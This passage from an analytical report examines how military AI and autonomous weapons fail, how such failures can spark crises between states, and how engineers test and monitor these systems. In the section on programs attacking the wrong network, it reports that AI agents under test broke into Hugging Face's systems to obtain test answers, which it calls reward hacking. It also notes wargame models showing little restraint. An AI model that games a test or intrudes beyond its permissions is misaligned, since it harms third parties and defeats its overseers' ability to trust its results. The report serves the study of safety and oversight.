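Scharre thinks better testing and training can reduce such failures but never eliminate them. He bases this on normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable.

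Perrow's standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. A second valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. Each fault was ordinary, but nobody had foreseen the combination, and the operators could not understand what was happening quickly enough to stop it.

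The F/A-18 shootdown fits this pattern fairly well. Interference produced a false missile track, a readiness command had an effect the operator did not expect, and the interceptor hit an unrelated jet. The Tornado is a weaker example because the Army already knew that Mode 4 performed badly. Scharre himself says that the IFF failure and the operators' excessive trust were preventable.

Researchers who study high reliability organisations are more hopeful. They argue that a more careful organisation might have prevented some such accidents by acting on known warnings. The best military evidence for this view comes from the US Navy, which lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. In the next 40 years it lost one submarine, which had not been certified under the programme.

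Scharre accepts that SUBSAFE worked but doubts that every force with autonomous weapons could copy it, because submariners are a small, specialised community and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones. His doubt seems justified, given that the Army left a known IFF problem unfixed and the new shift on the Gettysburg did not learn that the ship's IFF was failing. Still, the submarine record suggests that "inevitable" accidents need not be frequent. Commanders need to know whether a particular weapon will fail every month or once a century, but normal accident theory gives no failure rate.

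A related reply is that well-tested automation can do better than people, and Scharre grants that it may in normal conditions. In 2003 the Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and at least eight engagements succeeded. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. As Ding recounts in *Machine Failing*, official investigators found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while the crew reported it descending like an attacker. A program that used the altitude data directly would not have made that mistake. But the display had no indicator for the rate of climb, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times. The case therefore supports better displays as much as more automation.

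Scharre's concern is the rare day when every copy of a system fails together, so good average performance does not fully answer him. Tests can support a claim about that day only if they include the conditions that cause it. Scharre also warns that a failure rate of one in 10,000 sounds safe but would produce hundreds of wrong shots over millions of encounters with friendly forces. A fair comparison of crews and machines would require each one's rate of wrong shots per friendly aircraft encountered, in the same conditions. The Patriot record cannot provide these rates, because in one shootdown a crew approved the computer's mistake, and in the other the computer fired after an operator's mistake.

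## How faults lead to cyber-attacks and to crises between states

A fault can lead to a cyber-attack in two ways. An autonomous program may attack a network it was not meant to attack, or an intruder may use a bug in a weapon to take it over. If the result harms another country, that country's leaders may mistake it for a deliberate act by the country that operates the system, which can cause a crisis between the two governments.

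### Programs that attack the wrong network

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to their test.

Stokel-Walker (*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, 2026) interviewed experts who disagreed about whether the agents had gone wrong. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, said the agents had done what OpenAI asked, although by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. Breaking into another company was not an acceptable way to finish the task.

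Hobbhahn's view fits the definition of abnormal behaviour better, because OpenAI neither intended nor expected the intrusion. But Woodward's remark helps identify the type of fault. Nobody has reported that the agents' code or hardware broke down. The agents pursued a good score in a way that defeated the purpose of the test, so this was a logic fault known as reward hacking, which a military program could also have.

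The known damage was small. The agents reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reconstructed the incident from a log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its agents were responsible, but a government whose program broke into a foreign network might not admit it.

Older malicious software has also spread beyond its targets. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, came to light in 2010 after reaching about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, which have not acknowledged it. In 2012, The New York Times reported that officials blamed the spread on an error in the code. Stuxnet did little harm on most of those computers because it checked for the equipment used at Natanz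 before acting.

NotPetya had no comparable check. It began in Ukraine in June 2017 and wiped computers around the world, including those of the shipping company Maersk, the drugmaker Merck and some Russian companies. American officials put the damage at about $10 billion, and the American and British governments blamed the Russian military, which Russia denied. The spread was abnormal, and the program seriously faulty, if its makers meant to hit only Ukraine. If they did not care where it went, it behaved as they expected, and they were reckless.

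Developers of an AI agent cannot list in advance every network it might enter, because the agent makes plans as it runs. Stuxnet and NotPetya copied themselves by fixed rules, so their developers could at least have studied where they might spread.

### Bugs that open a weapon to intruders

An accidental bug can help an enemy. If a drone's software does not check the contents of a command, an operator's typing mistake may send the drone to the wrong place, and an intruder may be able to do the same on purpose. More than half of the new flaws that Liang and colleagues found in drone autopilots were of this kind. Not all of them would be useful to an intruder, but fixing such a flaw can make a drone safer and more secure.

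Scharre argues in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* that autonomy makes a takeover more dangerous. An enemy who finds a weakness in a crewed fighter might ground it, but would struggle to take control with a pilot in the cockpit. To operate a remotely piloted drone, the enemy would have to reproduce its controls. With an autonomous weapon, the enemy would need only to change the high-level orders, which the weapon would then carry out itself, and one such weakness could expose a whole fleet.

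GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) contains the best-known official findings on how common such weaknesses are, and blames them on the growing use of computers in weapons and the Pentagon's late start in protecting them. From 2012 to 2017, the Pentagon routinely found that most of the systems it was developing had weaknesses that could threaten a mission, according to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018). The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018) reports that GAO thought these were probably a fraction of the total because the tests were limited. The Hill's *GAO audit reveals cyber vulnerabilities in US weapons systems* describes officials who were confident in their systems' security but could support this only with a list of installed protections, not test results.

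These findings are too old to show how exposed American weapons are now, since developers may have corrected many of the weaknesses. But weapons stay in service for decades, and GAO warned that the Pentagon probably had an entire generation of systems whose designers had not adequately considered cybersecurity. Three years later, GAO found that of four military services, only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on writing cybersecurity requirements into contracts.

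A GAO report of June 2026 found that the Pentagon had cut nearly 100 civilian posts at its weapons-testing office, DOT&E. Some of the remaining staff now cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and troops could receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls (Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026)). Before that report, DOT&E already had too little data to judge whether the systems that US Cyber Command uses for its own operations could withstand a cyber-attack. If testers report fewer weaknesses in the next few years, that may be because fewer people are looking for them.

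### Why a victim may not recognise a malfunction

Suppose that an autonomous patrol boat fires on a foreign coastguard vessel. The coastguard crew would see the same thing whether the boat's government ordered the attack, the boat malfunctioned, an intruder from a third country took it over, or it followed its programming in a situation where no commander would have wanted it to fire.

*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that outsiders can observe what an autonomous system does but cannot inspect its program or assume that it interprets orders as a human crew would. Sailors can understand that they must defend a territorial claim without starting a war, but CNAS wrote that the most advanced AI of the time could not. Today's language models interpret such orders much better, but the models in Payne's wargames showed little restraint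 when carrying out their instructions.

Some of this uncertainty is much older than AI, because governments have never fully controlled their forces. CNAS cites the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in 1815 because news of a peace treaty had not reached them. An autonomous weapon that has lost its radio link could likewise keep attacking after a ceasefire, and the other side might conclude that the ceasefire was a trick.

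An apology may not settle the matter. Suppose that officials in the victim's capital think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely, and that the boat's owner then says it malfunctioned. A government whose boat really had malfunctioned might say so in 99 cases out of 100, but a government that had ordered the attack might say so in 90. The chance that it was an accident is then

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52,

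which is hardly higher than before. The victim needs evidence that an attacker would find hard to fake.

Leaders may be unsure whether an attack has happened. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recalls that a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles in 1983. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. Horowitz worries that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to question its warning.

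### The four phases of a crisis

Sisson divides a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. The initiation is the cause, which may be a technical failure or a government's decision to use an AI system in a dangerous or provocative way. The action is what other states observe the system doing. The effect is the harm to people, infrastructure, armed forces or the environment, and the response is what the harmed country does about it.

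An invented incident between two rival countries, Northland and Southland, shows how little each side might know at each phase.

| Phase | What happens | What Northland knows | What Southland knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | A program that defends Northland's naval network loads an outdated list of hostile computers | Its defences are running normally | Nothing |
| Action | The program disables 40 computers on the list, which now control Southland's coastal radar and port traffic | The program has stopped an intruder | Northland's navy has attacked its computers |
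| Effect | The radar goes dark, and two ships collide in the port, killing nine people | Nothing until the news reports appear | Nine people are dead, and it cannot watch its coast |
| Response | Southland sends out armed drones and switches its coastal missiles to automatic | Southland is preparing to fight for no obvious reason | An invasion may be coming |

If one of Southland's drones now mistakes a Northland airliner for a bomber, the response to the first crisis starts a second. Sisson warns of this kind of spiral, because each AI system a country uses in its response can also fail.

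The best chance to stop the crisis is before Southland responds. Southland cannot see the records that would explain the attack, and Northland, which holds them, does not know that they are needed. If an officer in Northland checked the program's log after the first news reports and called Southland within the hour, the drones might stay on the ground.

Sisson's categories are less helpful here. The outdated list could count as an identifiable error, one of her three types of technical failure, although strictly that type covers errors in an AI model. The incident also fits accidental disruption, one of her four types of government use. The other three are intentional disruption, accidental destruction of a system and intentional destruction of a system. Southland has to decide whether the disruption was accidental or intentional, and Sisson's model gives it no way to do so. Sisson says she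 designed the model to be useful in discussions between governments, not to predict events, and that there is no accepted method for estimating how likely such crises are.

### Flash wars

Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that escalates faster than people can control because autonomous weapons are reacting to one another. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when an automated trade interacted with high-speed trading programs and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the losses at about $1 trillion, though prices mostly recovered the same day.

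Some invented numbers show how a flash war could develop. Suppose that the defences of two countries answer each attack with one that is 20 per cent larger, and that each answer takes two seconds. After a minute there have been 30 answers, and the last is

1.2³⁰ ≈ 237

times the size of the first attack. If each answer were 20 per cent smaller instead, the last would be about a thousandth of the original size, and the exchange would die out. So whether the exchange grows depends on the size of the answers, not on their speed. Speed is dangerous because it leaves no time to correct a bad rule. With one answer a day, leaders would have a month to notice the pattern and stop it. Engineers who tested either country's system alone might see nothing wrong, since a slightly stronger answer can look like a sensible way to deter an enemy.

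The comparison with the stock market exaggerates the danger in some ways. Trading programs can interact in a fraction of a second, but drones and missiles need time to reach their targets, and their supply is limited. Programs that attack computer networks are more like trading programs. Armed forces also have strong reasons to keep control. Horowitz points out that they want weapons that work, test them strictly, and dislike giving up decisions about escalation. CNAS expects people to still choose how to respond to most incidents.

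In other ways the comparison understates the danger. After the crash, regulators introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading when a price moves too fast, and stock exchanges cancelled thousands of the worst trades. CNAS (2018) notes that battlefields have no such fail-safes. No authority can order both sides' weapons to stop, and nobody can reverse a missile strike.

No war is known to have started this way, so the argument that flash wars could happen rests mainly on an analogy with flash crashes in financial markets. The analogy is a more convincing reason to be careful with automatic responses than to expect such a war.

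Horowitz describes a danger that develops more slowly and involves nuclear weapons. If leaders fear that AI will let an enemy defeat them very quickly, they may prepare to launch at the first warning. But AI that detected missiles sooner would give them more time to think. He expects much to depend on whether a government trusts its nuclear forces to survive a first strike, because a government with that trust has less reason to hand decisions to a machine.

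### Proposals for handling incidents

Three members of an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts replied to Sisson with suggestions for their governments. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, proposes that the two countries draw up a shared list of failure modes and incidents and agree on what counts as accidental or intentional disruption. He also wants a standard procedure for the two governments to contact each other when an AI system causes unintended effects. Finally, he wants ways to confirm that official messages are not AI forgeries, which would matter in the invented crisis because a fake call from Northland's navy could do more harm than no call.

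Sun Chenghao recommends keeping a detailed log that sorts errors by nature and impact, and building technical checks into crisis hotlines to help distinguish real failures from hostile acts. Northland could then send Southland the part of its log that shows the outdated list. The log would be persuasive only if the two countries had agreed beforehand on a format that was hard to forge.

Xiao Qian is more concerned with the rivalry itself. She thinks each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, so they should start by discussing less sensitive subjects, such as safety principles, and keep official channels open even in a crisis.

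CNAS has proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near foreign forces. Countries could also tell one another about deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents. One possible rule is that an autonomous system never fires first but returns fire if attacked. This rule would prevent many deliberate clashes, but it could make an accidental one worse. If a malfunctioning boat fired first, the rule would allow every properly working boat on the other side to shoot back.

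Rules for uncrewed systems could fill gaps in existing agreements. In March 2023, a Russian fighter struck and destroyed an American drone over the Black Sea. According to *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024), the fighter's manoeuvres would have broken the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. A 2014 memorandum between the United States and China also appears to leave out uncrewed warships. It instructs commanders not to point lasers at people but does not mention blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors.

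Shugart also suggests a way for a country to announce that it has lost control of an uncrewed vehicle. A warning before any shot would be much better evidence than an apology afterwards. Suppose that owners manage to send one in 60 per cent of real malfunctions, and that attackers send a false one in only 5 per cent of attacks, because it would put the victim on guard. If an accident and an attack seemed equally likely at first, a warning would raise the chance of an accident to

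0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 0.92.

If attackers sent false warnings half the time, the figure would drop to about 55 per cent. The owner also can't send a warning if it doesn't know that anything is wrong, as in Northland's case.

### Verification, secrecy and trust

Governments would have trouble checking whether others follow rules on autonomy. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, an account of a 2023 workshop on the CNAS proposal, says that a remotely piloted boat and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which nobody can inspect from a distance. The project therefore considered all uncrewed vehicles together. Kahl adds that civilian and military networks may contain the same AI software, so a ban on one use would be hard to monitor.

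Rules about visible behaviour avoid part of this problem, because observers can see whether a boat keeps its distance without inspecting its code. But they usually cannot watch a program move through a computer network, and CNAS doubts that the United States, China and Russia have clearly shared interests in cyberspace. An incidents agreement for ships and aircraft would therefore not have covered Northland's program.

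Secrecy makes error logs harder to share than a list of failure modes. An enemy could learn from a log which conditions confused a drone, then recreate them. Even general advice on testing could help a rival build more effective weapons, although CNAS points out that a rival's unreliable weapons are dangerous too. A list of failure modes reveals much less because it need not mention any real case, so sharing one seems the best place to start.

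The two countries also disagree about how to build trust. Shugart writes that China tends to want trust before it accepts verification, whereas Western governments hope verification will create trust. He adds that Chinese officials often treat military hotlines as a reward for good behaviour and deliberately raise the apparent risk of an accident to discourage American operations nearby. An officer who calls a hotline to explain a malfunction may therefore get no answer.

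Earlier agreements have a mixed record. Horowitz judges that the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. Indian and Chinese troops fought deadly clashes in 2020 despite several agreements about their disputed border. But both sides generally avoided using firearms, as they had agreed, which probably saved lives.

Shugart reports that exercises suggested such measures might not work in a full crisis. He thinks uncrewed vehicles could themselves have a calming effect, because leaders who lose a drone have no deaths to avenge. The loss of the American drone over the Black Sea, for example, did not lead to fighting. This calming effect would not help if a malfunction killed people, as the collision in Southland's port did.

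### What governments have adopted

Governments have mostly adopted statements of principle. Sixty countries have endorsed the non-binding *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023. Late that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to reopen talks between their armed forces and begin a dialogue on AI, according to Lawfare. In November 2024, they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the declaration nor the nuclear statement gives an officer a procedure to follow when a conventional weapon or a cyber program attacks another country by mistake.

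The proposed incidents agreement would supply one, but in March 2026 Horowitz still described it as something governments could negotiate. The repository of failures and near misses in the US Senate's draft defence bill would resemble Sun's error log. However, it would be an American record, so foreign governments would learn only what Washington chose to share.

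## How faults are found and contained

Engineers have six main methods for finding a fault before it does harm or limiting its effects. They use these to analyse the design, then to test the built system, and finally to monitor it in use. Hotlines and shared error logs help only after a fault has done harm.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A list of parts and their functions | A table of how each part can fail, with causes, effects and controls | Software faults, and trouble between parts that all work |
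| Fault tree | One unwanted event and the failure rates of parts | The combinations of failures that cause the event, and its probability | Logic faults, which rarely have a known rate |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | A diagram of who or what controls what | Commands that are dangerous in some situations, and rules to prevent them | Malicious programming |
| Fault injection | A working system or simulator and a list of faults | The system's response to each fault | Logic and planted faults that nobody put on the list |
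| Field testing | The finished system and realistic missions | Observed failures and a limit on the failure rate | Malicious programming with a rare trigger |
| Runtime monitor | Live readings and set limits | A warning, a restriction or a stop | Logic faults that stay within the limits |

### Analysing the design

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through the system part by part and record how each part could fail, why, what the effect would be, and how the failure could be detected. This suits hardware because a part such as a pump or a diode has few ways to fail and often has a long service record. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA suits AI poorly. The method assumes that parts fail at random and at measurable rates, and software does not fail that way.

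Engineers have tried to adapt the method. Pan and colleagues add data, models, human organisation and enemy action to the sources of failure that the analysis covers. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, provide questions to ask about an AI component. For example, do its errors follow a pattern, does a small change in the input change the output a lot, and does it degrade gracefully near the edge of the conditions it was built for? For the target classifier on an armed drone, the last question might produce this row, set out vertically:

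| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and function | Target classifier; labels vehicles in camera images |
| Failure mode | Labels a civilian fuel tanker as a missile launcher, with high confidence |
| Cause | Few training images showed tankers covered in snow |
| Effect on the drone | The tanker joins the target list as an ordinary entry |
| Effect on the mission | The drone destroys the tanker and kills its driver |
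| Means of detection | Probably none before the strike, unless a radar disagrees about the vehicle's shape |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Controls | Require a radar match; bar strikes in snow until engineers have retrained and retested the model |

Asking about small changes would add another row to the table, for a label that switches between "tanker" and "launcher" from one frame to the next. But the table can include only failures that somebody thought of.

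A fault tree works in the opposite direction. Engineers start with one unwanted event, such as the strike on the tanker, and work back through everything that could cause it. They join causes with "or" if any one of them is enough and with "and" if all of them must occur. Suppose the drone mislabels a vehicle if its camera fails (one mission in 1,000) or its model errs (one in 100), and that the operator's order to stop fails to get through one time in 50. If these are independent, the chance of a wrong strike is

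(1 − 0.999 × 0.99) × 1/50 ≈ 0.00022,

or about one in 4,500. The camera's failure rate can come from the records of thousands of identical cameras. The model's rate comes from tests, and if it is one in five in snow, the chance of a wrong strike there rises to about one in 250. The least reliable number in the tree therefore has the most influence on the answer.

STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from commands instead of broken parts. Engineers diagram which people and programs control which equipment and what feedback they get. They then ask when each command would be dangerous to give, to withhold, to give at the wrong time, or to continue for too long. For example, the Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 launched after its operator commanded it to become ready. That command would have been reasonable in another mode, but the battery was in automatic mode.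 An STPA could have produced a rule that the battery must not accept "ready" in automatic mode until the crew confirms the mode.

Khlaaf considers System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), or a technique like it, necessary for finding behaviour that emerges from interactions between parts that each work correctly. STPA does not give a failure rate, so engineers can't use it to determine which danger is most likely. It also misses sabotage unless the analysts include a malicious controller or supplier.

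### Grading software under MIL-STD-882

MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), is the US Department of Defense's main safety standard. It normally measures risk by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, it replaces probability with how much control the software has, because estimating how often a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" and cannot rely on historical data.

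The standard combines five levels of control with four levels of severity to give an index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work. The table shows the index for two of the severity levels.

| The software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic (could kill) | Marginal (could cause lost work days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acts alone, and nobody can step in safely | 1 | 3 |
| 2. Acts alone but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 3 |
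| 3. Needs a person or another system to complete its command, and has redundant, independent safeguards | 2 | 4 |
| 4. Only informs decisions | 3 | 4 |
| 5. Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 |

A drone that wrongly strikes a fuel tanker could kill people, so the severity is catastrophic. If the drone attacks by itself before anyone can step in, its software has level 1 control and an index of 1. The developers must then analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Adding a five-second delay during which an independent device can block the strike reduces the software's control to level 2, but the index stays at 1.

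If an operator must approve each strike and redundant, independent safeguards cover each known hazard, the control level is 3 and the index is 2, so the developers no longer have to analyse the code. If the operator sees only the classifier's label, the approval is not independent of the classifier and would not justify this lower grade. Such an approval may add little protection, as the Tornado's loss shows.

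The index determines how much work is required, not the level of risk. If the developers of an index 1 system do not finish that work, they must record the software's contribution as a high risk. The programme manager then has to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

Even a thorough developer will have trouble checking a learned model. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that software checks normally compare a program with a specification of what it should do. A classifier's specification is mostly implicit in its training images, so there is little to compare the classifier with. Khlaaf still recommends basing AI risk assessments on MIL-STD-882E because it covers the whole system, but would add a precise description of the conditions in which the system is meant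 to work.

The 2012 standard, MIL-STD-882E, has been amended once, by Change 1 of 27 September 2023, which GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists as the current version. Two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), explain in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that the change added civilian harm to the dangers designers must consider. In a second presentation, *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), they reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition, 882F, would follow if senior officials approved it. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in an instruction dated 1 May.

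Neither the 2012 text nor the additions that DeLuca and Vega describe include a separate way to grade learned models. The Department of Defense says system safety engineering must develop further to handle autonomy and AI. Until it does, developers have to apply rules written for conventional code and decide for themselves what "analysis of design" means for a neural network.

### Fault injection and field trials

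Once a system exists, engineers can inject faults into it, as researchers did with bit flips in neural networks. They might freeze a camera image or delay a message, then record whether the system detects the fault and how it responds. Pan and colleagues treat this as accelerated testing. If a camera freezes on one flight in 1,000, testers would need about 100,000 ordinary flights to see 100 freezes, but they can inject that many in an afternoon. These tests measure how well the system handles a frozen image, not how often images will freeze.

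Field trials can measure how often the whole system fails, but they need large numbers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for missed triggers. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

When a system passes every trial, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is one in 1,000. A single failure in those trials would raise it to about one in 630.

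MIL-STD-882E generally reserves "improbable" for accidents with a probability below one in a million. Showing this by testing alone would require about three million trials without such an accident, which would take more than 800 years at ten trials a day. In practice, a claim that an accident with an autonomous weapon is improbable has to rest mostly on analysis and simulation.

The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Suppose all 3,000 flights were in clear weather, but one real mission in 100 is in snow and the drone fails in half of those. Its failure rate in service would be at least one in 200, five times the bound, even though the testers calculated the bound correctly. Kroll and Berzins expect learned systems to do worse in service than in tests because no dataset can cover everything that happens in the real world.

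Varying the conditions helps only if testers vary the right ones. *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* (Wojton and Porter, 2020) gives the example of a ground vehicle that must stay on the road. Testers might vary how sharply the road's edge contrasts with its surroundings, but the vehicle may be responding to a rise in the ground. They would then make poor predictions about a road with a flat edge. Likewise, a simulator may model a sensor's physics accurately but never change the angle of a gun barrel, even though the system uses that angle to judge whether a vehicle is a threat.

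Wojton and Porter want developers to record a system's internal decisions throughout its life, as well as what it senses and does. Testers could then check, for example, whether a vehicle stayed on the road for the reason they had assumed. The records would need strong protection from an enemy, as would error logs shared between governments.

### Runtime monitors

Some faults will still get through, so engineers may add a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the system and stops it when it leaves set bounds. MIL-STD-882E ranks such protective devices below removing a hazard by design but above warnings, procedures and training. It advises against relying on procedures and training alone where an accident could kill.

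A simple monitor might check a drone's position, the time since launch and the age of the operator's last message. Every second, it compares these with the approved area and the time limits, and it disarms the warhead if any limit is exceeded. If the drone flies at 50 metres per second and needs three seconds to turn back, the monitor must act at least 200 metres before the border, allowing one second for the check.

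The monitor uses the same check to stop the drone from crossing the border, whether the cause is a coding error, a flipped bit or a planted command. It can also act when all three channels in a two-out-of-three vote agree on a dangerous course. Because the monitor may be only a few hundred lines of ordinary code, engineers can analyse it far more thoroughly than the model it supervises.

A monitor that checks only a drone's location and timing would not stop it from attacking a fuel tanker it had misidentified, because the drone would be in the right area at the right time and would pass every check. To recognise a tanker, the monitor would need its own classifier, which might make the same mistakes as the drone's. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The monitor also needs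 its own source of position, because a false satellite signal could give both it and the drone the wrong location if they shared a receiver.

Kroll and Berzins accept that bounds can support strong claims about a learned system's safety, but warn that these claims depend on hard-to-check assumptions. For example, someone has to decide that everything inside the approved area is safe to attack, but a refugee column may enter it an hour later. They are also sceptical about using a person as the monitor, because supervisors of automated systems lose practice, get tired of alarms and misunderstand which mode the machine is in.

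### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to apply MIL-STD-882E. The weapons must also resist tampering, show their status clearly to trained operators, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

One rule requires something similar to runtime monitoring. A weapon must complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A system can check the time and area limits with a clock and a navigation receiver. Detecting that the surroundings no longer match the training data is much harder. Larwood and colleagues say it is also much harder to warn users that a system is near the limits of its intended conditions.

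Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. Testers have to look for unanticipated emergent behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram AI functions with new data. After the first operational tests, any change to the system requires further testing to check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The military service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the environment that require new tests.

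The department asks for "sufficient confidence" but does not say how much. One programme could offer 300 trials without a failure and another 3,000, and both could claim to comply. Officials could require each programme to state the failure rate its tests support and the conditions of those tests, rather than set a single figure for all weapons, which would make little sense.

Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. The exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against very fast or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis, the systems involved in the best-documented accidents, broadly fit that description, so the senior review would probably not cover weapons like them, though the testing rules would still apply. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is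 an urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not mention the testing rules, which are in a separate section.

### Why a safe default is hard to define

A weapon in flight that detects a fault cannot stop, as a factory robot usually can, and each alternative has its own dangers. If a drone destroys itself, fragments fall on whatever is below. Flying home or to an empty field requires working navigation, which may be the part that failed. Asking an operator what to do requires a radio link. An enemy who learns how the drones are programmed to respond to faults can also exploit that response, for example by jamming the link so that every drone turns back.

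For a ship under attack, holding fire can be the deadlier choice. Suppose its identification equipment fails while an unknown object approaches, and that the object is a missile with probability q. Say that holding fire against a missile costs 30 lives on average, and that shooting down a friendly jet costs two. Firing then costs fewer lives on average if

30q > 2(1 − q), or q > 1/16.

The crew should fire if the chance of a missile is above about 6 per cent. But if the object might be an airliner with 200 people on board, rather than a jet, the threshold rises to about 87 per cent. A default of "hold fire" would therefore be right near a civilian air route but wrong off a hostile coast with no other traffic. Commanders can set the default for each mission, but a wrong setting is then another possible cause of an unintended engagement.

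The same calculation suggests that when identification equipment fails, automation would be better used to alert the crew and show them what evidence remains. The crew of the Gettysburg did not have that information when they fired. But when there are only seconds to decide, someone still has to choose the default action beforehand.

### Test capacity and faster fielding

Independent testing has shrunk as the Pentagon has tried to field weapons faster. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the weapons-testing office, DOT&E, to drop functions that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). An October 2025 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office put the cut to DOT&E's budget at nearly 80 per cent.

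The military services run most of the tests that DOT&E oversees, so weapons are still tested when the office shrinks, but with fewer independent checks. Breaking Defense reports that DOT&E removed 90 programmes from its oversight list and lost expertise in fields such as electronic warfare. GAO (2026) found that a halt to a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months. Directive 3000.09 makes DOT&E responsible for setting standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and for collecting data after fielding.

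The gap is widest in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps. Scanlon reports that in February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on this route. Some DOT&E staff told GAO they feared that the services could use it to avoid certain tests.

The Pentagon says the reorganisation saves $300 million a year and serves "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". There is a serious case for speed, since a weapon that arrives five years late protects nobody in the meantime, and tests against an enemy's old jammers reveal little about the new ones. Early use can also expose faults that a test range would not. Defense Daily's *GAO* quotes the head of the audit agency calling the department "alarmingly slow" to deliver new weapons while threats keep changing.

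Wojton and Porter describe a way to get some of these benefits with less risk. A force first tests and fields one limited function under human supervision, collects extensive data, and only then allows the system to do more. Each supervised mission serves as another realistic trial. This works only if someone records the failures and has the authority to stop the next step. That is harder to ensure with fewer independent testers.

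In a review of the Pentagon's test policies, GAO also recommended involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development, using detailed digital models and getting regular feedback from users. It found that the policies for the middle tier and for major weapons largely omitted these practices. Adopting them could save time by finding faults before they become expensive to fix, which is consistent with Ding's criticism of waterfall development. This is a better reason to involve testers earlier than to employ fewer of them.

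The cuts are not the only reason for weak testing. A GAO official quoted in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) said that such problems had persisted for 35 years under many administrations. No one has shown that the cuts have caused an accident, and this would be hard to show because the shortfalls GAO warned about would be undocumented.

Outsiders now have less evidence to judge by. DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website by August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to explain the removal.
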